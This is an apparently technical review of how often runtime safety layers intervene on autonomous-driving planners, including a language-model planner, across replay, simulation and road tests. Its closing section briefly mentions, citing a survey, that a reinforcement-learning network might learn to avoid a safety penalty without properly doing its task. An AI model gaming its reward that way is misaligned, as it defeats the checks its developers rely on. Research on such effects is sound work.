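The fixed traffic helps engineers compare two versions of a layer. Both versions face the same situations, so any difference in the number of rejections comes from the layer.

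### Safe-distance rules on larger datasets

The Munich study covers four trips by one car. Cameras above a road can record thousands of vehicles, and researchers have applied formal distance rules to such recordings. These rules are only part of what a verified layer checks, but close following caused more than half of the justified rejections in Munich.

In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch studied whether an automated car that keeps a provably safe gap would fit into normal traffic or leave so much room that other drivers kept cutting in. They used 2005 recordings from the US Next Generation Simulation programme, covering 6,101 vehicles on a stretch of US Highway 101 and 2,442 on Lankershim Boulevard. They treated every vehicle as automated, driving exactly as the human had but reacting faster, and assumed that all vehicles could brake at 8 m/s².

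When two vehicles have the same speed and brake equally hard, the safe distance is the speed multiplied by the reaction time. At 20 metres per second, that is 40 metres for a human who needs two seconds to brake fully, and 6 metres for a machine that needs 0.3. The share of data points with an unsafe gap changes accordingly:

| Reaction time | US Highway 101 | Lankershim Boulevard |
|---|---|---|
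| 0.2 s | 1.09% | 2.86% |
| 0.3 s | 1.09% | 3.26% |
| 0.4 s | 1.46% | 4.12% |
| 2 s (human) | 61.02% | 51.63% |

Every row uses the same recorded traffic. The shares leave out data points where the gap was more than five times the safe distance, and including them would lower every share. That cut-off depends on the reaction time, so the rows cover slightly different sets of data points.

Gaps were unsafe much more often just after another vehicle had cut in. Even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the gap was too short in 14.12% of these cases on the highway and 10.62% on the boulevard. A layer would therefore often have reason to reject a proposal even though its planner had made no error.

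Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, replayed two merging scenes from INTERACTION, a dataset of dense traffic, and checked several rules at every step. With a reaction time of one second, drivers broke the safe-distance rule about 8% of the time in the German scene and 4% in the Chinese one. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind, but those violations made up close to zero percent of total time because the rule applies only at the instant of the lane change.

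A pass-or-fail check also treats slight and serious violations alike. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) instead scores drivers in Waymo's Open Motion dataset on how well they kept the safe distance, where 1 means full compliance. The overall score was 0.867 over 14.3 million data points. Just over half of drivers kept the rule strictly, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75. Perception errors in the dataset caused some of the lowest scores.

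### The same gap under different parameters

Much of the difference between these results comes from the assumptions behind the safe distance. A common alternative to the formula used in Munich is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel developed. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives its rule for two cars in one lane:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c

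Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a during the reaction time and then brakes only at a comfortable rate b, while the front car makes an emergency stop at rate c.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies this rule to highD, a collection of drone recordings from German highways, to select scenes in which danger arises. According to *The highD Dataset* (2018), the collection contains 16.5 hours of video and more than 45,000 kilometres of driving. The 2024 paper's parameters roughly match the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour.

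For two cars that both travel at 100 km/h, the published parameters give very different gaps:

| Parameters | Reaction time | Rear car's acceleration | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Lösch, automated car | 0.3 s | 0 | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m |
| Pek and Althoff, BMW tests | 0.3 s | 0 | 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 28 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation*, highD | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
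| Althoff and Lösch, human driver | 2 s | 0 | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56 m |
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 61 m |

A driver who follows at 30 metres passes the check in the first two rows and fails it in the other three. Hasuo's example has the same short reaction time as the first row but requires more than seven times the gap, mainly because the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one. A rejection rate from recorded traffic is hard to interpret without these parameters.

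Some researchers base the parameters on recorded human driving. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies that selected RSS parameters from highD, and *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues) calibrates the model on recordings of everyday driving. If engineers choose parameters so that most human driving passes, a low rejection rate on the same recordings follows from that choice and is not independent evidence that the layer rarely intervenes.

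Recordings such as highD also cannot show how many crashes a layer would prevent. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes highD as mostly low-risk driving with no collisions, so every gap in it that a formal rule classifies as unsafe ended without a crash.

### Replaying a learned planner's proposals

Few researchers have formally checked a learned planner's proposals in recorded traffic, and none appears to have repeated the Munich study with a network in place of the driver. The nearest equivalent is *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), which puts a safety layer around a large language model.

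The software describes the traffic scene in words, and the model returns three driving actions in order of preference, such as "decelerate" combined with "follow lane". The layer works out which states the car could reach without hitting anyone while carrying out the first action. If no such states remain before the planning period ends, the layer rejects the action and tries the next one. A fail-safe trajectory takes over only if the layer rejects all three.

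The replay used 800 urban scenes from the MONA dataset, removing one randomly chosen vehicle from each and having the model choose actions in its place. The check on these actions was much easier to pass than the one in Munich. It compared them with the recorded motion of the other vehicles, not with everything those vehicles could lawfully have done. By default it looked one second ahead (25 steps of 0.04 seconds), while the Munich planner looked five seconds ahead. It also left out traffic rules, because many of the recorded drivers had broken them.

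Pooled over several versions of the test, the model's first choice passed in 90.5% of scenes where the recorded driver stayed in lane, 83.9% where the driver moved to the left lane and 74.3% where the driver moved to the right, but only about 13 of the 800 scenes involved a lane change. When the researchers compared instructions to drive aggressively, cautiously or in no particular style, at least one of the three choices passed in 99.8% of scenes on average.

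The layer rejected about one in ten of the planner's first choices, but the fallback would have had to act in only about one scene in 500. The second and third choices also come from the language model, so the planner can still make the decision after the layer rejects its first choice.

Lin and colleagues also trained two models, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3, on highD recordings. After training, each model's first choice passed the check in more than 99% of the urban scenes. The scenes and the check stayed the same, so the improvement came from the models. The Munich study could not make this comparison because it had only one human driver.

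Each scene in this replay contains a single decision, so one hazard cannot cause several failed checks in a row, as it did in Munich. The replay also ends before the chosen action has any consequences. When the model drove in a highway simulation, the car executed a fail-safe action in 3.8% to 26.9% of steps, depending on the traffic and on how strict the check was.

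## How often do safety layers intervene in simulation and on the road?

In closed-loop tests, published intervention rates range from about one step in a thousand to more than one in four. On public roads, SafetyNet, a 2021 system with a rule-based layer, used its fallback 7.9% of the time. Several other teams report how many collisions their safety layer prevented but not how often it acted, though their results sometimes imply a minimum intervention rate.

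### SafetyNet in simulation

Vitelli and colleagues kept 80 of their 380 hours of recorded driving for testing. They simulated the 25-second scenes in it with the neural network alone and again with the rule-based layer switched on. In each scene they noted whether any of five events occurred, and then converted the totals to events per 1,000 miles:

| Event | Definition | Network alone | With the layer |
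|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Less than 5 cm from a road boundary, obstacle or road user | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | No collision, but within 25 cm of a road user, under 1.5 s from hitting one, or under 1 s behind one | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Discomfort braking | Jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | More than 5 m/s slower than the recorded driver, and behind the recorded position | 213.9 | 277.0 |
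| Deviation from route | More than 10 m from the centre line of the route | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The network collided about once every 11 miles on its own and about once every 217 miles with the safety layer. These collisions include nearly touching the edge of the road. The layer also made the ride smoother by almost eliminating discomfort braking. But the car fell behind the recorded driver more often, with 63 more such cases for every 87 collisions avoided. Vitelli and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off.

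The paper does not report how often the layer intervened in simulation, only the share of interventions due to each cause. The main causes were trajectories that left the drivable surface, ran into the predicted position of another road user, left too small a gap, required too much steering jerk, or touched a static obstacle. A manual review of the failures also found that the network sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights, which the paper attributes to artificial shifts in the car's position added during training.

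The event counts set a minimum for how often the layer intervened. Each scene counts at most once for each kind of event, and a scene can end differently only if the layer changed the car's motion in it. The number of scenes with discomfort braking fell by 289 per 1,000 miles, so the layer must have intervened in at least that many scenes, or one every 3.5 miles. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, 1,000 miles would fill 9,600 scenes, and the minimum would be 3% of them. The true share could be much higher, because many interventions would not have changed any of the five counts.

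Vitelli and colleagues also trained planners on 5, 50 and 150 hours of driving. Those with less than 50 hours drove erratically and sometimes did not move at all, but with the safety layer on, collisions stayed close to zero for every planner. The published comparison leaves out each planner's intervention rate, so we can't tell how much more often the layer had to intervene for the weaker ones.

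### SafetyNet on the road

The team then tested the planner with 300 hours of training on a real car in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. Over more than 150 miles, the car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked vehicles. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

Vitelli and colleagues take this to confirm that the network drives safely more than 90% of the time and needs protection for the rest. That conclusion holds only if every intervention was justified. The team did not sort the road interventions into justified and unjustified ones, and the extra passiveness in simulation suggests that the layer was sometimes more cautious than necessary.

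The figure also does not measure what passengers experienced. The fallback can keep a steady speed or a distance from the vehicle ahead, so the car may have followed its lane normally for much of the 7.9%. Vitelli and colleagues do not report the number, length or causes of the interventions on the road, or how often the safety drivers took over.

A 150-mile drive is long enough for a rough estimate of the time spent under the fallback, but too short to estimate a collision rate. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, there would be about 0.7 collisions on average in 150 miles.

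### Rejections on nuPlan

For nuPlan, *Mosaic* reports separate rates for the planners and the emergency stop. The test covered 1,118 scenarios (166,806 time steps) in which the surrounding vehicles reacted to the car. The rule-based check assumes that other road users keep their current velocity and rejects a trajectory if the car would cause a collision within two seconds.

The safety check rejected the trajectory from the learned planner, FlowDrive\*, in about 617 steps (0.37%). In 197 of those (0.12% of all steps), it also rejected the trajectory from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that runs alongside, and the car began an emergency stop. In the other 420 or so, the rule-based trajectory passed and the car could keep driving. Counting only emergency stops would therefore miss about two thirds of the rejections of the learned planner.

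As in the cruise-control test, we can't work out the share of runs affected from the share of steps. The 197 emergency steps could have come from 2 to 197 scenarios, or 0.2% to 18% of the total.

The car does not always follow the learned planner's trajectory even when it passes, because *Mosaic* scores the trajectories that pass and executes the one with the higher score. PDM-Closed scored higher in 28.8% of steps and the learned planner, FlowDrive\*, in 18.6%. The rest were ties, which go to the learned planner. If the scoring counts as part of the safety layer, the intervention rate is about 29% instead of 0.37%. The scoring could reasonably be counted, since time to collision carries half the weight in the main part of the score.

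FlowDrive\* also combines a neural network with its own process for generating varied trajectories and selecting among them. It scores 92.96 on the same benchmark, compared with 85.37 for the purely learned version, whose trajectories would probably fail the check more often.

Some of the emergency stops may not reflect the quality of either planner. The combined system caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. The developers inspected those 16 and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of these scenarios began in a collision or just before one, and the other five contained false or unstable detections that nuPlan replays as real objects. The layer would presumably brake in such scenarios whatever the planner proposed.

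*Mosaic* was also tested on interPlan, a set of 80 more unusual scenarios, where FlowDrive\* scored only 44.05. Interventions are probably more common there, but the published results don't include rejection rates.

The nuPlan benchmark does not require researchers to report how often a safety layer intervenes. Its closed-loop score combines measures such as collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version with more realistic reactive traffic, adds the share of scenarios without a major failure and the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5. A planner that drives well on its own can get the same results on all these measures as one that a good fallback constantly corrects.

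### Rates in highway simulations

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a straight three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. Their planner chooses the car's acceleration and steering with an optimiser rather than a neural network. It learns only how much weight to give speed, smoothness and motion sickness, based on the reactions of simulated passengers.

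Every quarter of a second, a safety supervisor checks whether the first 1.5 seconds of the plan would cause a collision or take the car off the road. If the plan fails, the supervisor searches a fixed list of constant commands and, among those that pass, picks the one that changes the car's speed and heading least. If none passes, it picks the one that delays the predicted violation longest. The check relies on a forecast of what other vehicles will do, so Mo and colleagues claim no formal guarantee.

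The study covered three passenger types, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, with 256 one-minute training drives for each of the nine combinations. The supervisor changed the command in 1.621% of the steps, or about 37 minutes out of 38 hours. The car never collided. In 34 steps, no command on the list passed the supervisor's check.

The rate ranged from 0.625% to 4.271% across the nine final controllers. Each figure comes from only four one-minute drives, or 960 steps, so the lowest rate represents 6 altered steps and the highest 41. One awkward encounter lasting a few seconds could account for much of the difference. The controller with the highest rate served a passenger who cares only about speed, but the fastest of the nine, which served the same type of passenger, had a rate of just 1.354%.

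The supervisor's intervention rate leaves out another kind of substitution. When the optimiser cannot find a feasible plan, the software replaces the plan with zero acceleration and steering towards straight ahead, then passes it to the supervisor. If the supervisor accepts this replacement, the step does not count as an intervention. Mo and colleagues found 106 steps in which the car exceeded its normal motion limits, 90 during these replacements and 16 while the supervisor was intervening. The largest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit of 2.2 m/s².

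In the highway simulation by Lin and colleagues, the safety layer used a fail-safe action in 3.8% to 26.9% of steps. How strong the layer's guarantee is depends on the predictions for other vehicles. Some tests used the most likely motion, and others used sets of possible motions, which make the check stricter.

### Faults inserted by the researchers

In the CARLA driving simulator, *Synergistic Simplex* puts a verified safety layer around TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into driving commands. The proof covers stationary obstacles tall enough for the lidar to detect at their distance, and holds up to a maximum safe speed.

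The researchers recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in place, so the planner failed to respond to the obstacle in every run. This is a sound way to test whether the safety layer works, but the resulting intervention rate does not measure how often the network would fail to respond to an obstacle by itself.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected network hit it in all ten runs, and both versions of the safety layer stopped the car in all ten. In the test with the obstacle beside the lane, described earlier, nine runs with the older layer and three with the newer one did not finish. These runs presumably ended in emergency stops, because none ended in a collision and the simulation stopped whenever the car came to a halt.

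A count of emergency stops leaves out the throttle releases, which lengthened the newer layer's completed runs to about 15 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for the unprotected network. The paper charts how often each level of response occurred but gives no totals in the text.

### Safety gains without an intervention rate

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used a theorem prover to establish which accelerations keep a car from hitting the one ahead in a single lane, however long the drive lasts. They built two safety layers from the resulting formula and tested them in highway-env, a simple highway simulator where a neural network chooses to brake, accelerate or "idle" (do neither). One layer, a monitor, replaces an unsafe choice with braking. The other, a shield, masks unsafe choices, so the car takes the network's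 most probable choice among the rest.

Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead made an emergency stop. The unprotected network crashed in 99.6% of them, and it never crashed with either safety layer. Each layer must therefore have intervened in nearly every run, but the researchers do not report the share of steps in which it did.

They do report that the shield chose "idle" in 6.3% of steps and the monitor never did, which allows a rough estimate of how often the shield changed the network's choice. The monitor lets through any safe choice the network makes, so the network seems hardly ever to have chosen "idle" when that was safe. When the shield chose "idle", the network's first choice was probably to accelerate, which the shield had ruled out. If so, the shield changed the network's choice in at least about 6% of steps. The estimate is uncertain because the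 two layers led the car into different situations.

A shield of this kind can also have a low intervention rate because it checks actions only in states that match its mathematical model. Highway-env sometimes produced speeds outside the range the model allows, so Prebet and colleagues had to widen the accepted range. Otherwise, the shield would have switched off and recorded no interventions at those moments.

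They then trained a second network on traffic in which other cars often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs without a safety layer, but formal analysis found thousands of situations in which it chose an unsafe action. Simulations of these situations produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard. Randomly sampled runs can miss most of a network's unsafe choices, and an intervention rate measured in the same runs would not count them either.

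*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds five hand-written rules to TransFuser v6, a later network of the same family, without retraining it. The rules limit throttle, braking and steering for obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. If a command breaks a rule, the car executes the nearest command that satisfies all of them. The limits come from standard formulas for stopping distance and cornering, but no proof covers the whole system, and the rules depend on the network's own perception.

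The tests used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the share of routes completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%. On the familiar routes, it lowered that share from 93.3% to 92.3% and the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give no intervention rate. They argue that the guard should do nothing when the network already drives well, so the score lost on familiar routes measures how often it intervenes unnecessarily. But the lost score reflects the effect of the interventions, not their number. The guard could trim the throttle needlessly every few seconds without affecting the score, while a single needless stop that lasts until time runs out could ruin the score for a whole route.

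Other results suggest that the guard intervened often. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, so the guard probably slowed it on at least about a fifth of routes. Part of this increase may be chance, since the scores for the unguarded network come from a public leaderboard, not a new run. Counting the corrections directly would have been easy, because the guard can trace each one to the rule that caused it.

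On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of scenarios that the network handles well, the guard also lowered the share of routes completed cleanly from 99.0% to 94.8%. Without a count of interventions, it is again unclear whether a few long stops or many small corrections caused the loss.

Some studies demonstrate a safety layer on too few cases to calculate an intervention rate. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes the method behind *Mosaic* and illustrates it with a single lane change. The car stays in its lane until a fast vehicle has passed when the check is on, but moves in front of that vehicle and collides with it 3.4 seconds later when the check is off.

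### The rates side by side

| System and test | Verified layer? | Exposure | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet, San Francisco | No | Driving time over 150+ miles | 7.9% under the fallback |
| SafetyNet, simulation | No | Simulated miles | Not reported; at least one affected scene per 3.5 miles |
| *Mosaic*, nuPlan | No | 166,806 steps | 0.37% with the learned planner rejected; 0.12% with an emergency stop |
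| Mo and colleagues, during learning | No | 552,960 steps | 1.62% |
| Mo and colleagues, final controllers | No | 960 steps each | 0.63% to 4.27% |
| Lin and colleagues, highway simulation | Yes, if the predictions hold | Steps | 3.8% to 26.9% |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, obstacle beside the lane | Yes, for stationary obstacles | 10 runs, each with an inserted fault | 3 runs with an emergency stop |
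| Prebet and colleagues, car ahead braking | Yes, for a single lane | 1,000 runs | Not reported; nearly every run |
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, Fail2Drive | No | 300 runs on each type of route | Not reported |

The table is weak evidence that proofs make layers intervene more, even though a verified layer intervened in the highest share of steps, because the planners also differ. Lin and colleagues' planner is a language model, whereas Mo and colleagues' optimiser already penalises collision risk before the supervisor checks its plan. The verified layer in Munich rejected only 1.64% of a human driver's inputs in log replay.

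The SafetyNet and *Mosaic* rates also measure different things. SafetyNet checks for much more than collisions, and its fallback can drive normally for a while, whereas *Mosaic*'s last resort is full emergency braking at 8 m/s².

Converting every result to a rate per mile would not make them comparable, because a safety layer can change how far the car travels. On 220 simulated routes, the layer in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reduced collisions by 17%, from 117 to 97, but reduced collisions per kilometre by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62. These figures imply that the car covered about 14.3 kilometres without the layer and 17.3 with it. The same effect would lower the number of interventions per kilometre for a layer that keeps the car moving, and raise it for one that often leaves the car standing still.

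## What makes the rate high or low?

An intervention rate depends on the safety layer, the planner and the traffic, and a change in any of them can multiply the rate or cut it to zero. The layer affects the rate mostly through its conservativeness, which is how much safety margin it requires before it accepts the planner's proposal. Engineers set part of that margin deliberately, for example by deciding how hard the fallback may brake. The rest comes from gaps in the layer's information, such as missing traffic rules or blocked views.

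### One planner, two braking assumptions

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle, such as the end of a queue, at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h). A stationary vehicle has no braking distance of its own, so the stopping-distance formula shortens to

d = v²/2a + vδ

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a layer that assumes braking at 8 m/s² requires about 16 metres, made up of 12.1 metres of braking and 4.2 metres travelled during the reaction time. A layer that assumes 4 m/s² requires about 28 metres, because the braking distance doubles to 24.2 metres.

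Suppose the planner holds its speed until the car is 22 metres from the obstacle and then brakes at 5 m/s², which would stop the car 2.7 metres short. The layer that assumes 8 m/s² never intervenes, because the gap stays larger than the layer requires until the car stops. The layer that assumes 4 m/s² takes over at 28 metres, about half a second before the planner would have braked. On a trip with ten such queues, the same planner would cause ten interventions with the 4 m/s² layer and none with the 8 m/s² layer.

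Speed and reaction time matter too:

| Speed | Assumed braking | Reaction time | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 m/s | 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 16 m |
| 13.9 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.3 s | 28 m |
| 13.9 m/s | 8 m/s² | 1.0 s | 26 m |
| 27.8 m/s | 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 57 m |
| 27.8 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.3 s | 105 m |

The braking distances under the two assumptions differ by 12 metres at 50 km/h and by 48 metres at 100 km/h, so the choice of assumption affects the rate most on fast roads.

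The layer that intervenes less is safer only if its assumption holds. On a wet road where the tyres can deliver at most 5 m/s² of braking, the layer that assumes 8 m/s² would let the car continue at full speed until it was 16 metres from the obstacle. The car would hit the obstacle at about 8.5 metres per second (31 km/h).

Developers sometimes choose gentler braking than the car can manage, for comfort. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, simulated a car that could brake at 8 m/s² but planned its fail-safe trajectories with 4 m/s². They describe this as a compromise, because a gentler fallback makes rejections more likely. The car needs more distance to stop, and the layer has to predict other road users' movements for as long as the stop takes. From 9 metres per second, a stop takes 2.25 seconds at 4 m/s²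 and 1.1 seconds at 8 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 15.4 metres per second covers about 35 metres during the gentler stop and 17 during the harder one, so gentler braking makes the region that the car must avoid about twice as long.

### Hidden vehicles and uncertain positions

Orzechowski and colleagues tested their layer at three simulated junctions where a container, a building or a passing vehicle blocked the car's view. The layer assumed an unseen vehicle could be behind every relevant edge of the visible area, travelling at any speed up to 110% of the limit. At one junction, the container hid the main road until the car was about two metres from joining it. Without the assumption about unseen vehicles, the car approached at full speed, detected an oncoming vehicle after 2.1 seconds and braked too late to rule out a collision. With the assumption, it slowed early and gave way.

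The fail-safe trajectory also took over when the researchers had put no moving vehicles in the scene. Those interventions were unnecessary in hindsight, but they were justified under the worst lawful case because a vehicle could have been there. In the scene with the passing vehicle, the layer was stricter than even that standard required. The car's sensors had already covered part of the lane before the vehicle blocked the view, but the layer kept no record of this and again allowed for traffic coming from anywhere beyond the edge of the visible area. Recording what the sensors had covered would shrink the predicted regions without weakening the guarantee.

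A better planner could have avoided many of these interventions. The one tested followed the centre of its lane at a target speed and did not account for blocked views. Orzechowski and colleagues expect that a planner would rarely need the fail-safe trajectory if it slowed down earlier.

Their layer ignores hidden vehicles that would have to give way, which it can do only because its map includes the right-of-way rules. A layer without such rules has to allow for any vehicle going first, and that precaution was the largest single cause of rejections in the Munich replay.

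Uncertain positions can raise the rate further. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated small delivery drones that rely on satellite navigation and must stay 100 metres apart. A neural network told each drone to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The safety layer assumed the reported positions could be wrong by up to a chosen amount, treated each pair of drones as closer together by that amount, and checked the network's choice.

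With an assumed error of up to 42 metres in each direction, the layer changed relatively few of the network's decisions. When Zongo and Wei raised the assumed error to 60 metres without changing the network, the layer changed nearly all of its decisions in the tests where the true error was small. An error of 60 metres for each drone can bring a pair 120 metres closer together, which is more than the required separation, so the layer treated almost every encounter as dangerous. The extra interventions did not make the flights safer, since near misses were about as common as without the layer.

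One intervention can also lead to another. Projection moves an unsafe action only as far as the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often leaves a much smaller safe set at the next step, and after a few unsafe proposals in a row hardly any safe actions remain. The network then has fewer acceptable actions to propose, and the numerical solver is more likely to fail, as it did in a third of the emergency braking in the cruise-control test. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the set instead.

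### Two safety layers around one driving policy

The drone test changed only one setting of the layer. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tested two quite different layers around the same driving policy. The policy was a standard car-following formula, not a neural network, and it stayed in its lane and kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The simulated three-lane highway was full of deliberately aggressive drivers who followed at gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and cut in abruptly. Each layer supervised 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds, or about 7,200 kilometres.

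One layer assumed the worst case. It acted when the gap was too short to stop safely if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could, and it changed lanes only if no vehicle behind could reach the car. The other layer took the driving policy into account. Every 0.75 seconds, it simulated 1,200 possible futures of up to nine seconds, and it intervened only if another action was predicted to lead to clearly more safe driving than the policy's own. A short gap alone therefore did not trigger it if the policy was likely to widen the gap.

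| Measure | Worst-case layer | Policy-aware layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 1,000 km | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Hard brakes per 1,000 km | 95.5 | 3.9 |
| Lane changes started by the layer, in total | 5.8 | 339.8 |
| Collisions, in total | 66 | 43 |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

The policy-aware layer intervened about half as often, almost never braked hard, and had fewer collisions. The planner was the same, so the whole difference in the intervention rate came from the layers and the situations they led the car into.

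The rate depends on how lane changes are counted. A full lane change in this simulation takes six consecutive steps, and the published fractional counts fit a method that adds a sixth for each step. Counting every step as an intervention would give the policy-aware layer about 2,070 interventions and the worst-case layer about 720, reversing which layer intervenes more. The published rate is exactly the sum of hard brakes and lane changes, so it leaves out any light braking or coasting, which the policy-aware layer could also use to intervene.

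Cao and colleagues also ran a version in which both layers could only brake. The worst-case layer braked hard 92.6 times per 1,000 kilometres and the policy-aware layer 58.3 times. Allowing lane changes cut the policy-aware layer's hard braking to 3.9 times per 1,000 kilometres, but its total intervention rate fell only to 51.0 because steering replaced most of the braking.

The simulated traffic also favoured the policy-aware layer, which estimated how aggressive each nearby driver was by fitting the same kind of driver model that controlled the simulated vehicles. Real drivers do not follow such a model exactly, so the layer's predictions could be worse on real roads, leading to more interventions, more collisions or both.

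### Grading conservativeness

In 2026, two groups proposed ways to compare how conservative different safety layers are, but neither tested them on full-size cars. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) used simulated F1TENTH racing cars, which are one tenth of normal size. It defines one layer as at least as conservative as another if, in every state that the check can certify and for every action the planner proposes, the action the first layer executes leaves at least as much safety margin. For a car approaching an obstacle, the margin could be the distance that would remain between them if the car started to brake now. Braking harder or sooner never reduces that distance, so either change makes a layer at least as conservative as before.

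This definition compares layers in the same situation, so it does not determine which one intervenes more often over a whole drive. A strict layer may correct the car early and avoid several later corrections that a permissive layer would have to make.

The racing filter limits how much of the car's clearance from the track boundary the car may use up in one step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

Here h is the clearance and γ is the largest share of it that the car may lose. With one metre of clearance, the strict setting (γ = 0.08) requires at least 0.92 metres at the next step, and the permissive one (γ = 0.55) at least 0.45. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps with each setting. They then repeated the test with less grip and did not tell the filter:

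| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 |
| Strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 |
| Adjusted to the network's confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 |

Extra conservativeness added only a second per lap while the filter's assumptions held, and it prevented all ten crashes when they failed. The version in the last row becomes stricter when the laser scans differ from the network's training data. This worked on the slippery track because grip mattered most in the sharp corners, which were also unlike the training data. The scans contain no information about grip, so the method could fail on a slippery stretch that resembles the training data.

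Mootz and colleagues, who tested filters on the simulated ball in a maze, use the share of safe actions refused as their measure of conservativeness. How far apart their two filters are depends on the share of hazardous actions that each may accept:

| Hazardous actions the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, filter A | Safe actions refused, filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
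| 20% | 4% | 4% |

Filter A uses the planner's compressed description of the camera image, while filter B has a separate description trained only to tell safe from hazardous actions. The planner's description left out the block in the maze. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, there was no pair in which filter A accepted the safe action and refused the hazardous one. A filter that can't tell two scenes apart can avoid the hazard in one only by also refusing the safe action in the other.

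Mootz and colleagues then ran the same planner with each filter, set to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions. Filter A braked at least once in 79% of runs and filter B in 57%. The planner, starting points and goals were the same, so the difference came from the filters. Many interventions were still necessary, because 48% of runs without a filter ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. The ball reached its goal in 39% of runs with filter A, and in 72% both with filter B and without any filter. However, 6% of runs with filter B ended at a wall, compared with 1% with filter A.

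### What a planner learns while the layer is active

Training a planner with the safety layer on can change the override rate as much as changing the layer. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a network tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. When the layer replaces an action, engineers have to decide whether the network should learn from the action it proposed or the one the car executed.

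Suppose the network proposes accelerating towards an obstacle, the layer brakes instead, and the car earns one point for staying safe. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues compares four ways of learning from this:

| Learning signal | What the network learns from the example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action, full reward | Accelerating earned 1 point |
| Proposed action, reward minus a penalty of, say, 0.5 | Accelerating earned 0.5 points |
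| Executed action, full reward | Braking earned 1 point |
| Penalised proposal and executed action together | Accelerating earned 0.5 points and braking earned 1 |

With the first signal, the network gets credit for a mistake that the layer corrected.

Krasowski and colleagues tested these signals on their pendulum and drone tasks, using five learning algorithms with ten random starts each. On the drone task, where they compared the signals in most detail, the penalty gave the lowest intervention rate and the highest reward for both replacement and projection. Networks trained with it earned more reward than the average network trained without a safety layer. A constant penalty was enough, although the survey warns that in other tasks a network might learn to avoid the penalty without doing the task properly.

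Learning from the executed action improved the results for projection but worsened them for replacement. Krasowski and colleagues think this is because replacement changes the action more, so the network learns from actions it would rarely have chosen. The effect was strongest for PPO, a widely used algorithm that assumes its training data come from the network's current behaviour.

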